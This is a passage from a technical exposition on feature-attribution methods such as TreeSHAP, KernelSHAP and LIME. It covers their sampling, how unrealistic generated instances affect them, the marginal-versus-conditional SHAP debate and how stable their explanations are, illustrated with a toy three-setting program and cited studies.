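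The *path-dependent* version, from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, needs no background data. It takes the instance's branch at a split on a present feature, and both branches at a split on an absent one, weighting them by the number of training rows that went down each. The model already stores these counts. Because repeating this for every coalition would still take too long, the algorithm makes one pass through the tree, tracking what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. In the paper, explaining a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

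The *interventional* version takes background rows and computes the marginal game exactly. For one instance and one background row, the tree's output comes from a given leaf only if certain features have the instance's values and certain others have the background row's values. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that this yields a simple formula for each leaf's contribution, without listing the coalitions. In the toy program, with everything off as the background row, the leaves for runtimes of 40 and 80 are reached only when A has the instance's value, so they count positively, while those for 90 and 100 are reached only when A has the background value, so they count negatively. Each has a weight of one half, so A gets (40 + 80 − 90 − 100)/2 = −35.

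The path-dependent version has a serious weakness, which is that its answer can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose that in the training data A and B are both off in 40% of rows, both on in 40%, and on alone in 10% each. The average runtime is 73. One tree splits on A first and then on B, and another splits on B first and then on A. Both return the correct runtime for every input, but their attributions differ:

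| Version | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A split first | −25 | −8 | −33 |
| Path-dependent, B split first | −11.5 | −21.5 | −33 |
| Interventional, either tree | −19 | −14 | −33 |

In the first tree, the weights at the lower splits reflect the correlation between A and B. If A is known to be on and B is absent, the method averages over the rows with A on, 80% of which also have B on. But if B is known and A is absent, the method weights the two branches of the top split equally, so the correlation has no effect. In the other tree, the roles of A and B are reversed. The method therefore mixes the conditional and marginal games in proportions that depend on the shape of the tree.

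Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, found the same kind of reversal with two trees that were also statistically similar, so a training algorithm could plausibly have produced either. They showed that the path-dependent version doesn't converge to the marginal or the conditional game, even with very large data sets. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which two trees with identical predictions produce attributions of opposite sign for the same feature.

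The interventional version doesn't have this problem, but it takes longer, and its accuracy depends on the background. According to Filom and colleagues, doubling the number of background rows doubles the running time and typically halves the mean squared error. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows.

Since version 0.47, the Python package has automatically used the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two analysts with the same model can therefore get different attributions without having chosen different methods. shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent version.

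### What is random

People often describe LIME and SHAP together as methods that rely on randomly generated instances. The description fits LIME much better:

| Method | Where the values of changed or absent features come from | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| LIME for tables | new draws, one feature at a time | every generated instance |
| KernelSHAP | the background rows | the choice of coalitions, if there are too many to list |
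| TreeSHAP, interventional | the background rows | nothing |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | none; it averages over branches | nothing |

With ordinary background rows, KernelSHAP generates instances that may combine values in odd ways, but each value occurred in the data. A *k*-means summary replaces the rows with cluster centres. Users often pick background rows at random, so the results of KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP can vary with the selection. With a fixed background, TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time, and so does KernelSHAP if it covers every coalition.

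### The cost of exact values

Computing exact Shapley values for a model with $M$ features requires evaluating all $2^M$ coalitions, unless the model has structure that allows a shortcut. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and 20 have about a million. The largest software-tuning task from the first section has 88 features, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ coalitions. KernelSHAP's default budget for that task would be 2,224 coalitions.

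A simple way to estimate the values is to draw random orders and average the changes, but each output then helps with at most two features. KernelSHAP's regression uses every output for every feature. The choice of coalitions still matters. Suppose KernelSHAP sampled only two coalitions from the toy program, A alone and B alone. The fit would give A −20 and B −10, and because the total has to be −60, it would give C the remaining −30, although C does nothing. (With only three features, the package would list every coalition, so this error wouldn't happen in practice.)

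*Paired sampling* greatly reduces such errors. Whenever the method samples a coalition, it also samples the complement, which contains all the features left out. The complement of A alone is B with C, which has a runtime of 90. A alone changes the runtime by −20 and its complement changes it by −10, so the best fit makes A's attribution 10 lower than the combined attribution of B and C. All three must add up to −60, so this single pair gives A its exact value, −35. A second pair, B alone and A with C, gives B its exact value, −25, and leaves 0 for C.

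Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that this always works when features interact only in pairs, provided there are enough samples to determine the fit. *PolySHAP* extended the result by showing that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates without fitting the pairwise terms as a regression that includes a term for every pair of features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues then found the reason. The Shapley value depends only on the differences $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$ between the values of coalitions and their complements, and pairing separates these differences from the rest of the game.

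Sampling can also improve through a better choice of coalition sizes. With 88 features, plain KernelSHAP sampling is about 22 times as likely to pick a coalition of one feature as a coalition of 44. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter (2024) introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, makes every size equally likely. It also comes with a guarantee. With a number of coalitions that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, roughly $M \log M + M/\epsilon$ up to constants, the estimates $\tilde\phi$ satisfy, with high probability,

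$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

The left side is the total squared error, $\epsilon$ is the accuracy the user wants, and $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best additive explanation fits the coalitions. The guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions because their $\gamma$ is larger. In the toy program, $\gamma$ is 0 for energy and about 0.7 for runtime. KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a limited number of samples when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, but other researchers provided one in 2025.

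On average across eight data sets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP, but the gain varied widely. With ten coalitions per feature, its mean error was 92% lower on California housing data and 29% lower on a US health survey. These tests used tree models because TreeSHAP could compute the true values for comparison.

Later estimators fit more flexible functions to the sampled coalitions. PolySHAP adds interaction terms, which improves accuracy but becomes slow as the terms multiply. With 60 features, there are 34,220 possible three-way interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which uses boosted trees to find the interactions that matter and ignores those that can't affect the Shapley values. They compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 coalitions per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank. It had the lowest error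 on the four largest problems, which had 60 to 101 features, but another method did better on each of the four smaller ones. With 101 features, its mean squared error was about a sixth of Leverage SHAP's.

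## When generated instances do not resemble real ones

KernelSHAP fills in absent features from background rows, and tabular LIME draws each feature separately. Both therefore change some features without changing others that normally vary with them, so some of their generated instances are unlikely or impossible.

The toy program avoids this problem because all eight combinations run. Suppose instead that A turns on a cache and C compresses it, so C is allowed only when A is on. Two of the eight combinations, C alone and C with only B, are now impossible. With everything off as the reference, KernelSHAP queries both. C comes before A in three of the six orders in Shapley's average, and each of those three includes an impossible configuration.

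LIME also generates impossible configurations because it draws each feature independently. If the training table lists each of the six allowed combinations once, A is off in a third of the rows and C is on in a third, so LIME produces C without A in one out of nine instances on average.

### What a model returns for an impossible input

The runtime formula ignores C, so it returns 100 and 90 for the two impossible configurations, the same as if C were off. A model trained on logs of the program might return something else, because training constrains its output only where there are data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

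Take a decision tree that splits on C first. Whenever C is on in the logs, A is on too, so the tree has no reason to split on A in that branch. It predicts 80 if B is off and 40 if B is on. In the other branch, it splits on A and B and reproduces the formula. The tree is right about all six allowed configurations, but it returns 80 and 40 for the impossible ones. With everything off as the reference, the SHAP attributions for the runtime of 40 are:

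| Model | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −35 | −25 | 0 | −60 |
| Tree that splits on C first | −15 | −30 | −15 | −60 |

No test on a working program could distinguish these two models, yet A is the most important setting in one explanation and B in the other. Both explanations are accurate, since the tree does use C. Random forests contain trees like this because each split considers only a random subset of the features, which sometimes leaves out A. But a difference that exists only in configurations that can't run doesn't help an engineer understand the program.

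The same thing can happen to any model with dependent features. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that for every such model, there are many others that behave identically on real data, and SHAP can explain these models differently if it mixes feature values freely. Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes LIME and SHAP weaker audit tools, because explanations of a biased model may not reveal the bias, as Salih and colleagues warn.

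Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right explanation was known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five largest attributions to the first five features.

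SHAP with freely mixed values failed this test for a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. A version that sampled realistic values failed far less often. A point is an outlier in this data when its feature values don't match, and splicing a row of zeros with a row of ones produces such a point. Freely mixing values therefore made SHAP compare real outliers with artificial ones.

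Frye and colleagues present this as a case of uncontrolled model behaviour on strange inputs. That seems inaccurate, because the detector correctly treated the spliced rows as outliers and the fault lay in the comparison. So realistic sampling can matter even when a model handles strange inputs well.

### How often it happens

An unlikely instance and an impossible one are different problems, and Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured them separately.

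Burger added random noise to pairs of tumour measurements from a breast cancer data set, then counted how many of the results were unusually far from any real record, using a cut-off that about 10% of real records would exceed. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of about 0.998, 66.4% of the generated pairs exceeded the cut-off when the noise was independent, compared with 11.7% when the noise had the same correlation as the data. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31, the two rates were almost equal, at 7.5% and 7.3%.

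To measure impossible instances, Burger used five numerical features from the Adult data set, which comes from US census records: age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. Age, gains and losses can't be negative, and a week has 168 hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 instances in each of three ways:

| Method | Instances that broke a physical constraint |
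|---|---|
| Independent bell-curve noise | 72.86% |
| Bell-curve noise with the data's correlations | 73.20% |
| Resampling the 150 most similar real records | 0% |

Preserving the correlations didn't help, because a bell curve extends below zero whatever its correlations. Many people in the data have no capital gains and no capital losses. Noise centred on zero makes each of these values negative half of the time, so at least one is negative in about 75% of cases. These rates therefore apply only to bell-curve noise on features at the edge of their range, not to LIME or SHAP.

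In another experiment, Burger tested LIME itself on a random forest with two numerical features (age and working hours) and four categorical ones (type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship). For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's surrogate to several neighbourhoods of 1,500 instances. One neighbourhood came from LIME's own generator. The others came from the 150 most similar real records, either resampled whole ("joint resampling") or with their columns shuffled to break the links between features. A separate detector flagged anomalous instances.

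| Source of the instances | Flagged as anomalous | Top feature differs from joint resampling | Squared error on similar real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resampling | 4.20% | – | 0.0064 |
| Joint resampling, repeated | 4.23% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| All columns shuffled | 4.81% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own generator | 35.90% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |
| Real records, for comparison | 10.10% | – | – |

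Only 0.211% of LIME's instances broke a physical constraint, partly because capital gains and losses were not among the features. But more than a third of the instances were anomalous, and in 90% of cases LIME's most important feature differed from the one joint resampling gave.

Burger warns against blaming all of this on broken correlations, because LIME's generator differs from joint resampling in several ways at once, including how widely it samples and which population it samples from. Shuffling the neighbourhood breaks the links between features, but it hardly raised the anomaly rate and changed the top feature in 20% of cases rather than 90%. Similar records have similar values, so shuffling them seldom produces anything odd. Much of LIME's difference may therefore come from sampling the whole population instead of the area around one person.

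There are other reasons not to read the 90% as an error rate. Joint resampling is only a point of comparison, and nobody knows the correct top feature for these people. The accuracy test used each person's 50 most similar real records, which favours methods that sample nearby. Burger also switched off LIME's default binning of numerical features, so the figures don't describe the package as most people run it. With binning on, LIME draws values only from within the bins, so negative ages should not occur.

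Generated instances can also be realistic but too far from the point being explained to be useful. Burger trained a neural network to separate two classes of points on a plane, then fitted surrogates around 50 points on the boundary between the classes. Only 4.3% of the generated instances fell within 0.3 of the point being explained. Within that distance, the surrogates' mean squared error was 0.109, twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood.

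### When almost every random setting is invalid

Real software can have far more constraints than the toy program. *iSNEAK* (Lustosa and Menzies, 2023) presents a tool that helps people choose among software designs by asking them a few questions. The paper uses a model of Scrum, a way of running software projects in short bursts of work, as a test case. The model has 128 options and more than 250 constraints. For instance, a team that chooses to have no project manager can't also choose to have the project manager lead its daily meetings. Less than 2% of random settings satisfy all the constraints.

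Lustosa and Menzies avoid invalid settings by using PicoSAT, a constraint solver. Each time the solver finds a valid plan, they add a rule that excludes it and run the solver again. They collect 10,000 valid plans this way before any optimisation begins.

LIME and SHAP were not applied to the Scrum model, but the risk is clear. Each option has its own cost, effort and number of past defects, and a model that adds up these figures would return a total even for an impossible project. If an explainer chose options by coin flips, more than 98% of its queries would concern projects that no team could run. LIME and SHAP might do better, because LIME draws each option at its frequency in the training data, and SHAP would combine two valid plans that might differ in only a few options. But with 250 constraints, many of the combinations would probably still be invalid.

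One possible repair is to fit the surrogate only to valid plans found by the solver. This would remove the impossible instances but might introduce a bias, because plans that a solver finds one after another may not be typical of the roughly 10³⁷ that exist. Some systems need no repair because they have no constraints, including six of the smaller models that Lustosa and Menzies use, which have 6 to 12 variables each.

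### The dispute over conditional SHAP

SHAP can avoid unrealistic instances by using the conditional game, which fills in absent features only with values that occur together with the known ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether this is an improvement.

Suppose a model outputs −20A, where A is 1 when on and 0 when off. In the data, C always equals A, and both are on in half the instances. The instance being explained has both on, so its output is −20. The average output is −10, which leaves a difference of −10 to divide between A and C.

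| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| A | −20 | −20 |
| C | −10 | −20 |
| A and C | −20 | −20 |

The two games differ only when C is known and A is not. In that case, marginal SHAP draws A from the background data, where it is on half of the time, while conditional SHAP sets A to on because A is always on when C is. In the marginal game, C never changes the payoff, so A gets −10 and C gets 0. In the conditional game, whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole −10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets −5. Marginal SHAP has to query the model with A on and C off, which never happens in the data. Conditional SHAP avoids such queries, but it assigns half of the −10 to C, which the model ignores.

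Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider that a mistake. They distinguish between a property of the world and the number that someone enters into a program. A and C may be causally linked in various ways in the world, but inside the program the inputs cause the output, and changing the number for C does not change the number for A. They therefore argue that to find out what an input does, one should set it by hand and leave the distribution of the other inputs alone, as the marginal game does. This requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other outside the program.

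The dummy axiom doesn't prevent the conditional result, because C does change the payoff in the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already pointed out that some versions of SHAP credit features that the model never uses. They argue that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning when the game can be set up in so many ways, each with different results.

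Janzing and colleagues think Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right and their conditional definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional game more accurately.

One of their targets was *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Aas and colleagues start from the conditional definition and observe that features in real data are very rarely independent. They argue that when the dependence is strong, KernelSHAP can give a completely wrong answer, even for a linear model. Sarpong and Commey describe the worry in terms of risk management, where querying a model far from real data can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

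Conditional SHAP also has an advantage in the example of the formula and the tree, for someone who cares more about the program than the model. If the six allowed configurations are equally common, it gives A −6.7, B −18.3 and C −6.7 for both models, starting from an average runtime of 71.7. The values must match because it uses only configurations where the models agree.

Frye and colleagues add that for a perfect model, conditional values measure how much each feature helps to predict the outcome. To check this, they trained a random forest on survey data to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used its accuracy as the payoff in a separate Shapley calculation. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over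 the data.

Simulations have not settled the dispute because each side measured accuracy against its own definition. Aas and colleagues measured error against the true conditional values. In one of their tests, which used a linear model with three equally correlated features, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of the conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but they measured error against the marginal value, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They found that marginal SHAP was more accurate. These experiments test how well software estimates a quantity, but they can't show which quantity a user should want.

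Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, as described in the first section. Their example is the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, applied to an instance where every feature is 1, when each feature's average in the data is 0. Marginal SHAP attributes 1, 2 and 3 to the features, whatever their correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, conditional SHAP brings their attributions closer together, to 2.4 and 2.6.

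For scientific uses, they also show that changing the model can solve part of the problem. Their first gene model used a method that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. They then switched to Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads weight across correlated features. With that model, marginal SHAP could divide credit among correlated genes without crediting any that the model didn't use.

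Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the question is which inputs a program uses. Conditional SHAP cannot answer that, because it would give the same −5 and −5 for a model whose output was −20C, even though the two models would give different outputs if someone switched off C and left A on. But their argument doesn't make the model's output for an impossible input any more informative about its normal behaviour. For the tree that splits on C first, marginal SHAP correctly reports what the model uses but still misleads an engineer about the program.

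Another option is to use causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates the expected prediction after setting a feature to a value, rather than after observing that value, and allows the change to affect other features. In the −20A example, suppose that A switches C on. Setting C by hand then does nothing to A, so A gets −10 and C gets 0. If C switches A on, setting C also changes A, and each gets −5. If some outside cause sets both, the method gives the same result as marginal SHAP and makes the same impossible queries. Users must know the causal structure to use this method, and often they don't.

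### What realistic sampling costs

Marginal SHAP requires only a table of background rows, while conditional SHAP also requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every coalition. With ten features, that means about a thousand distributions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies having to estimate these distributions as the main disadvantage of the conditional version compared with the marginal one.

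Aas and colleagues tried several ways to do it. The simplest assumes that all the features follow a joint bell curve, so a formula gives the distributions. It has the weakness Burger measured, since a bell curve with the right correlations can still generate negative capital gains. A variant called a Gaussian copula uses the bell curve only for the links between features and takes each feature's values from the data, so they stay within the observed range.

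Their third method makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It weights each training row by its similarity to the instance on the known features, then fills in the absent values from the most similar rows. If the weights are nearly equal, this becomes ordinary KernelSHAP. The method worked very well with up to about three known features. With more, few rows are similar on all of them, and the bell-curve and copula methods did better. Aas and colleagues therefore tested a combination that uses similar rows for small coalitions and one of the other methods for large ones.

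Frye and colleagues used neural networks instead. One of their methods learns to generate plausible values for the absent features, and it can be reused for any model trained on the same data. The other trains a network to predict the model's output directly from the known features. This second method needs new training for each model, but it was more accurate on all four data sets and needed about a tenth as many model queries. On measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, its mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.029 for the generating network and 0.065 for freely mixed values. Part of this error is unavoidable, because a few features can't fully determine the output. With either method, the explanation depends on a second learned model, which can have errors of its own.

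These difficulties help explain why marginal SHAP is more common in practice. The R package shapr computes conditional values and, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), has a broad range of estimators. The paper notes that shapr's conditional estimates lacked confidence intervals with proven coverage, and it provides such intervals for a measure of importance over a whole data set.

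Other repairs keep the marginal question but restrict the generated instances. Sarpong and Commey describe a "manifold-aware" version of SHAP, which computes the interventional quantity using only realistic completions of each coalition. Similar work exists for permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model predicts. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that this method can be strongly misleading when features depend on each other, and favours retraining the model on the shuffled data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) instead restricts the shuffles, so that the existing model can be kept.

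Salih and colleagues recommend keeping the sampling unchanged and correcting the ranking afterwards. Their procedure, Modified Index Position, removes the top feature, retrains the model, and produces a new ranking from the changes in the order of the remaining features. It works with both LIME and SHAP, but it requires retraining and ranks features for the whole model.

Many variants of LIME change how it generates neighbours, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME (*ABLE*, 2025). Text needs a different approach because deleting words can leave broken sentences, as when "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad" (*LIME-LLM*, 2026). LIME-LLM instead uses a large language model to write fluent alternatives that change only the parts under study. This should keep the neighbours closer to real text, though a rewrite may change more than the intended word.

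Better sampling may not lead to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley explanations, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions improved the reviewers' performance over having no explanation, but the explanations made them more confident. The study left out versions that need a generative model, such as one of Frye and colleagues' methods, because these are often too slow for live fraud detection. It therefore doesn't show whether more careful conditional sampling would have helped.

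Realistic instances also don't guarantee that an attribution describes the instance in question. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that both LIME and SHAP can credit features that have no effect near the instance, even when all the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose that setting A chooses between two algorithms. B saves 40 seconds if A is on, and C saves 40 seconds if A is off:

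Runtime = 100 − 40AB − 40(1 − A)C

All eight combinations are allowed and equally common. With all three settings on, switching C off would leave the runtime at 60. SHAP still gives C an attribution of −5 because it averages over both values of A in coalitions where A is absent, and C saves time when A is off. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give −5 because the features are independent.

Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure of local explanation. One can also see it as a consequence of asking why the runtime differs from the average, since C contributes to that average. But an engineer who took the −5 to mean that C was speeding up this run would be wrong, even though every configuration SHAP queried was real.

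## How sampling noise and settings change or lengthen an explanation

Two people explaining the same model prediction can get different lists of reasons, even if they use the same method. *Which LIME should I trust?* groups these differences under the heading of stability and warns that users often can't tell what causes them. There are at least three causes, and they need different remedies.

Random sampling is one reason an explanation can change between runs. LIME generates new instances each time, and KernelSHAP may use different coalitions or background rows. This variation shrinks as the sample grows.

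Besides sampling noise, user settings such as LIME's kernel width or SHAP's reference instance can change an explanation. Drawing more samples makes the explanation under each setting more precise but doesn't make explanations under different settings converge.

Finally, an explanation can change with how the data encode a feature. Suppose a model stores A in two columns, "A on" and "A off", and gives each column half of A's effect. Its predictions for real configurations don't change. But with everything off as the reference, SHAP now gives each column −17.5, so B moves to the top of the list with −25. Adding the two columns' values restores A's −35.

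### How noise gives weight to a setting that does nothing

C has no effect on the toy program, but LIME will seldom give it a coefficient of exactly zero. With a very wide kernel ($p = 0.5$), the best weighted sum for the runtime is 107.5 − 35A − 25B. Its error is

$$f - g = -30\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This error equals −7.5 when A and B match (both on or both off) and +7.5 when they differ, so its standard deviation is 7.5. C is unrelated to the error across all eight combinations, but in a random sample the two are usually slightly correlated. Suppose LIME generates 100 instances, half of them with C on. A and B match in 28 of the 50 with C on and in 22 of the 50 with C off. The error then averages −0.9 with C on and +0.9 with C off, so the fit gives C a coefficient of about −1.8, as if C saved time.

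The typical size of such accidents is the coefficient's standard error:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{7.5}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of generated instances, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a setting that is on half of the time. The standard error is 1.5 with 100 instances and 0.21 with the package's default of 5,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many instances. A and B have the same standard error as C, so even 100 instances are enough to rank A above B almost every time.

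The model always returns the same runtime for the same configuration. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) points out that LIME's data therefore contain no noise in the usual statistical sense. Instead, the part of the model that the surrogate can't represent acts as noise. The surrogate can represent the whole energy formula, so C's coefficient for energy is essentially zero in any reasonable sample.

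KernelSHAP gives C exactly zero in the toy program because it can list every coalition, but with hundreds of features it has to sample them. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) applies SHAP to networks that classify handwritten digits and have no connection to some of the pixels. SHAP still scored many of those pixels above a chosen threshold. The unconnected pixels made up 57% of all pixels above the threshold with 10,000 samples, 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million. The paper attributes this to SHAP's inability to look inside the network. Sampling error seems a likelier cause, because an exact marginal calculation gives zero to any pixel the network ignores.

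### How much explanations vary between runs

Complaints about LIME's instability go back to its early years, and most of the repairs discussed below date from 2019 to 2021. Newer measurements are mixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill hidden patches with realistic generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so the added realism somewhat reduced stability.

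SHAP can vary more than its reputation suggests. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the instance fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with 100 random background rows. For a neural network trained on a large credit data set, the top three features differed in 49% of the pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 43%. The data set has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, and the variation came from the choice of background rows. With 1,600 rows, the top three features differed in 19% of the pairs.

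The problem was much smaller on German Credit, a data set of about 1,000 loan applicants, where the top feature differed in 4% of the pairs. But one applicant, whom the model gave a 94% chance of being a bad risk, got two explanations with no top-three feature in common. One listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while the other listed savings, the current account and credit history. This case was extreme, since the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

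The attributions changed little in all of these comparisons. The lists probably changed because several features had similar attributions, so a small shift was enough to reorder them.

Retraining can also change an explanation, though it changes the model too. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, give the example of an applicant who raises their income because an explanation pointed to it, but then an update makes credit score the main factor. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the effect of retraining with that of KernelSHAP's own noise across 435 pairs of features. The noise made the order of 11% of the pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200, while 87% were unstable across 20 separately trained neural networks. But Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more on their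 two smaller data sets and rerunning SHAP mattered more on the two larger ones.

### Grouping ages into ranges

Analysts often group ages into ranges before training or explaining a model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained one person's predicted income twice with the same model. Age ranked first in importance when they used exact ages and fifth when they grouped ages into 12 ranges. They warn that a lender could group ages this way to hide its reliance on age. Merging racial categories could also reduce race's importance to almost nothing.

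Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether LIME is equally sensitive, and whether the changes are larger than those from rerunning the explainer. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and used the same forest throughout. In each test condition, the forest received the midpoint of an age range instead of the exact age, with ranges of either equal width or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time, with three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME. Patel turned off LIME's default binning because it would have grouped the ages even in the control condition.

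Patel measured noise by rerunning each method on the exact ages with different random seeds. A value of 1 in the table means that grouping changed age's attribution as much as a rerun did.

| Age ranges | KernelSHAP, change ÷ noise | LIME, change ÷ noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
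| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so only with three ranges. LIME's low values are partly due to its greater noise, which was about five times SHAP's as a share of the total attribution. Patel compared grouped and exact ages using the same random draws, so a value below 1 means that grouping had a smaller effect than the difference between two ordinary runs, not necessarily that it had none.

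The figure of 59 is so high because SHAP's noise was only about 0.04 percentage points; the median change in age's attribution was small, at about 2 points. In the other five conditions the median change was below 0.7 points. The ranking of features hardly changed, and for the median person the top three stayed the same throughout. This is a smaller change than the fall from first to fifth place in the 2025 example, but that example concerned one person and a different data set. However, with three equal-width ranges, age moved at least one place under SHAP for 80% of Patel's cases.

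It isn't clear that the change in SHAP's explanations was an error. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against background rows with rounded ages. With three equal-width ranges, everyone under about 41 becomes 29, which is a real change to the input. Ordinary checks would miss the effect on the explanations. The forest's accuracy barely changed, yet in every condition, between 45% and 94% of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The study covers one feature, one data set and one type of model, so the ratios may not apply elsewhere.

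### Why explanations get too long

Suppose the toy program had 50 settings like C that do nothing. LIME's package reports ten features by default, so after A and B it would fill the other eight places with whichever of these settings got the largest coefficients by chance. With 5,000 instances, those coefficients would mostly be between 0.3 and 0.5 in size, compared with 35 for A. On average, only about one of the eight settings would reappear in a second run.

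For a related reason, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, advise against using LIME on data with irrelevant features. When a label depended on only one of two features, LIME still gave weight to both. But in some of their data sets they had flipped half of the labels at random, and the decision trees LIME was explaining did use the irrelevant feature, so giving it weight wasn't LIME's error.

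SHAP can produce a long explanation even without sampling noise, because its attributions must add up to the total change in the prediction. Suppose ten settings each trigger the same shortcut, so the runtime falls from 100 to 40 if at least one is on. If all ten are on and the reference has everything off, SHAP divides the −60 equally and gives each setting −6, even though any one of them is enough to guarantee a runtime of 40.

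A *minimal explanation* in the logical sense is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and from which nothing can be removed. Here it has one entry instead of ten. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares the two kinds of explanation on three data sets of network traffic:

| Features in the data | Features with a positive SHAP attribution | Features in one minimal explanation |
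|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against SHAP because it counts every positive attribution, however small. A minimal explanation also omits information. The shortcut example has ten equally valid minimal explanations, and a user who sees one won't learn about the other nine settings.

The usual remedy is to show only the top few features. This makes the list readable and can make it more stable. In the toy program, it also removes C. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on German Credit, the top two features differed in 14% of the pairs of runs and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background.

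A shortened SHAP list no longer adds up to the prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that passes a shortened list to a language model, which turns it into prose. The top five of the system's 17 features carried 67% of the total attribution, so the list left out a third. Reaching 80% took eight features. A single entry for "all other features" would at least show the reader how much is missing.

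KernelSHAP selects ten features by default. Their attributions still add up to the same total, so they include the credit for all the other features. When Hwang and colleagues used this selection on heart data with 278 features, two runs typically shared only about five of their ten features.

### Repairs

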